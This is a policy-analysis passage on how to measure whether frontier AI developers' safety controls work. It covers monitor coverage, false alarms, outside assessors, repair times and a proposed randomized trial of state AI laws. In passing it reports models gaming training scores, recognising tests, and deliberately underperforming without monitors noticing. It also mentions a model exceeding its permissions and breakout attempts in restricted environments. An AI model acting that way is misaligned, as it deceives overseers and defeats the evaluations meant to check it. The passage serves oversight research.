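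The EPA's auditors exposed a faulty email filter by sending four messages with made-up personal data. An AI assessor could similarly stage a prohibited action in a sealed environment, where it can cause no harm, and record whether anyone responds. The test should cover the whole process, because an alert is of little use if nobody reads it.

If monitoring covers 80% of agent activity, flags 90% of the violations within it and gets 75% of those flags to a reviewer in time, the developer stops only 54% of violations (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75). Published figures usually concern the middle step, flagging. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected around 90% of a set of known tricks that models use to get good scores without doing the task. But Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises the flagged activity and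 people review it.

Detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted case. Suppose agents run a million sessions and 100 involve a violation. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to check more than 100 alarms for each real violation, and tired reviewers would probably miss some violations.

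Tests of the models themselves are informative only if the models behave much as they would in actual use, and some models can tell the two apart. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing.

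Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary tasks but recognises 80% of tests and follows the rule in all of those. If it behaves as usual in the other 20%, testers will see violations in about 1% of their tests. Running ten times as many tests would not fix this, because the confidence interval would narrow around 1% rather than 5%. Counting the cases in which the model mentions the test gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one, since it may do so without mentioning it.

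This weakness does not affect a check of whether a monitor is switched on. It matters less when an assessor feeds the monitor a recorded violation than when the assessor waits to see whether a model will commit one. Where it does matter, realistic tests and records of ordinary work can reduce the problem. A developer should also publish how often its models appear to recognise tests, so that readers can judge how far to trust a good result.

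### Dates of repairs and decisions

CISA's record with federal agencies shows why a measure of repair time must include unfinished repairs. Suppose a developer finds ten faults, fixes six within five days and leaves four open for 200 days. The average for completed repairs is at most five days, but 40% of the faults are still open after a month. Reporting the share still open after 30 and 90 days would keep the developer from appearing faster by ignoring the hardest repairs.

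A repair should count as finished only when somebody repeats the test that exposed the fault. The measured repair time could also start when the fault arose, rather than when it was discovered. Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April 2026 but were not discovered until July, so even an immediate repair would have left the fault in place for about three months. It isn't always possible to establish when a fault began, but a developer that keeps old configuration files often can.

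The record of changed decisions is meant to show whether a framework ever makes a developer act differently. An entry might describe a company that planned to release a model on 1 October, found in a test on 20 September that the model exceeded its permissions, and postponed the release on 25 September because a named clause of the framework barred it. The record should include reviews that changed nothing and cases in which managers overrode the framework. If 50 reviews have led to no changes, the plans may all have been sound, or the reviews may be a formality.

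When a company holds back a release, it has to record the reason at the time, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of things. On that account, the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them. But if the model would have failed as a product anyway, the framework did not change the decision.

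### Who should do the measuring

Homewood and colleagues propose that companies hire outsiders to review whether they follow their frameworks. A company might hire a large accounting firm, a specialist in testing AI models, or both. The cheapest review relies on high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes. The most thorough adds internal procedures, interviews with staff, system logs and tests of live systems. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by 2025.

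Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They recommend that these assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. The first trial was METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring, and one evaluator worked on it for three weeks. In the second, the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators could not query the model involved, which shows that working on the premises does not guarantee full access.

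*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, compares security regimes in seven areas, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then sketches three regimes for AI developers: mandatory standards with government inspectors, an authorisation that developers need before federal agencies use their models, and a certificate from an industry body. All three deal with security, such as preventing the theft of a model, but not with every danger that a safety framework covers.

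*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

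*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes internal checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm within a set time, training stops automatically.

| Proposal | Access | Independence | Cost | Confidentiality |
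|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Ranges from high-level documents to live systems | Outside firm that the company chooses and pays | Fees and staff time, rising with depth | Ranges from no disclosure to a detailed report |
| Embedded assessment | Systems, staff and documents, much as an employee has | Evaluators control their report; the company hosts them | Staff on both sides; many hours of supervision | Detailed public report every quarter, with limited redactions |
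| RAND: mandatory standards | Inspections and government break-in tests | Government body with legal powers | Highest for companies; new public staff | Results go to the regulator; the public sees totals and named violators |
| RAND: federal authorisation | Security plan, scans and periodic audit | Outside assessor; government decides | Medium, and only for companies that opt in | The company submits its security plan to the government |
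| RAND: industry certificate | Scans and periodic audit | Outside auditor; industry committee decides | Low | Public list of certificates and of failures to comply |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company's own staff, with access for auditors | Company's leaders decide | Staff time and delayed training | Mostly internal; public findings after serious incidents |

Access largely determines which measures an assessor can collect. A reviewer who reads organisation charts can't measure coverage or detection, and could end up judging controls from documents and screenshots, as USAID's evaluators did. An embedded evaluator or a government inspector could collect all six measures, and the inspector could also demand access from a company that refused it.

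A safety case gives outsiders specific claims to test. For example, OpenAI now says that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools and continuously has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments. Its published account contains no independent coverage figure to support the first claim. An embedded evaluator could check that claim by searching the company's computing records for agents with no matching monitoring log.

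### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry that an assessor could take knowledge of training methods to a competitor, or that attackers could steal the assessor's notes. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, dividing the work so that no one person sees everything, and recording which files each reviewer opens.

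Charnock and colleagues add that working on the premises can be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to send access credentials over the internet. They would also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. American law already bars some senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs freely.

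Companies are also wary of what an assessor might find. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one takes on a legal risk that its less open rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass its subject would be worthless. Developers could still correct factual errors, publish a reply and ask for sensitive details to be removed.

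They also mention a clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would reassure developers but bias the published results. If four of ten assessments went badly and those four developers withdrew, the public would see only the six favourable reports. A better compromise would be to let the developer delay publication for a fixed time while it repairs a dangerous fault.

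Reviews could also take engineers away from their work. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis of transcripts and messages cost about $400,000. Few organisations can do such work, so a surge in demand could take evaluators away from testing new models. Charnock and colleagues reply that standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would cut the cost, and that undetected faults are expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought great cost and delays to its research.

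Homewood and colleagues suggest the document-based review as an option for companies concerned about cost. It may be a sensible first step for a company that has never had a review, but a favourable result could easily give outsiders more confidence than it should. A company with little money would learn more from testing five important controls than from having an accountant review the documents describing all of them.

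Government inspection draws the strongest complaints about burden. Mitch and colleagues accept that mandatory standards would cost the industry the most, and that strict rules can favour large companies. They therefore propose matching the duties to the computing power used to train a model, so that only the largest models would face government break-in tests. Developers would have 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones, and these deadlines would suit the measure of repair time well.

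A mandatory regime also needs enough inspectors. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of staff investigating breaches of American health privacy law fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose. Outside checks can also be poor. In the payment card industry, some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received certificates. Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards highest for security, but they say they lacked the public data to establish which existing regimes produce the best results, so their ratings are informed judgements. The measures above would supply some of the missing data.

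OpenAI calls the safety cases it proposes an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. That is a good reason to expect errors in a safety case, and so to have outsiders test its main claims. thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If that body audited its members, the arrangement would resemble RAND's industry certificate.

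Publishing every measure in full could help attackers or reveal how a company does its research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Its list of information to disclose includes how a developer has stress-tested its safeguards and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. California could ask developers to include the six measures in the summaries of internal risks they already send the state.

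### A study of whether the law changes controls

Measuring a control once can show that it works, but not that a law is the reason. Researchers need a comparison for that, and the state laws allow two imperfect ones.

The main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so researchers could compare developers just above that line with those just below it. But very few frontier developers are likely to be close to the line, and the larger ones also have more money for safety. Following one developer as it crosses the line would remove some of the differences between developers, though the developer might improve its controls in advance or hire more staff as it grows.

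Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, while California and New York require none. The same large developers will probably fall under all three laws, which would leave no unaudited group for comparison. But researchers could compare two sets of controls at each developer before and after the audits begin: those promised in its framework, which the auditor will check, and similar ones it runs without having promised them.

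Suppose 20% of the controls in each set fail in 2027. In 2028, 8% of the promised controls fail and 15% of the others. Better tools or public pressure could explain the five-point improvement in the controls the auditor did not check. The promised controls improved by a further seven points, which is the estimated effect of the audit. That estimate would be too high if staff neglected the other controls to prepare for the auditor, and too low if the audit encouraged them to fix both sets.

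A random draw would give stronger evidence. It could also separate the effect of reporting from the effect of checking, which no study of FISMA has done. With ten developers and 60 controls at each, a trial could work as follows:

1. Assessors test a small random sample of the 600 controls to establish a starting failure rate.
2. A lottery selects half of the controls for an extra written report every quarter.
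3. A second lottery, independent of the first, selects half of the controls for an outside re-test within six months. The others wait until the end of the year.
4. At the end of the year, assessors who don't know the results of either lottery test all 600.

New York's agency can require additional reports, so it could start by requiring them for a random half of each developer's controls. If 20% of controls fail without the extra report and 10% fail with it, about 200 controls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would have 300 in each group, and it would need the extra 100 because controls at the same company share staff and software and don't provide fully independent evidence.

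Repairs to shared systems could also make the comparison less clear, as they would in a trial on federal systems. Randomising the order in which whole companies receive audits would avoid this. But ten companies can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so a difference would have to be very consistent to be distinguishable from chance.

The researchers should publish their interpretation of each possible result before the trial begins.

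| Result at the end of the year | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Controls with the extra report fail less often, even without an early re-test | Reporting improves practice by itself |
| Controls with an early re-test fail less often, and the report makes no difference | Outside checking improves practice; the extra report adds only paperwork |
| The report helps only where there was also an early re-test | Reports work when somebody checks them |
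| Developers' own scores rise, but the final tests show no improvement | Ceremonial compliance |
| Reported controls improve while the others get worse than at the start | Staff moved their effort to whatever they had to report |

If the reported controls failed three percentage points less often, the result would be inconclusive. The 95% interval would run from about nine points less often to three points more often, which is compatible with a useful effect or none. The trial also measures only the value of more reporting among companies that already have to publish a framework, so it could not show what those companies would have done without any law.

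For the comparison based on the Illinois audits, researchers would have to re-test controls during 2027, before the audit duty begins, because nobody can measure later how well those controls worked at that time.
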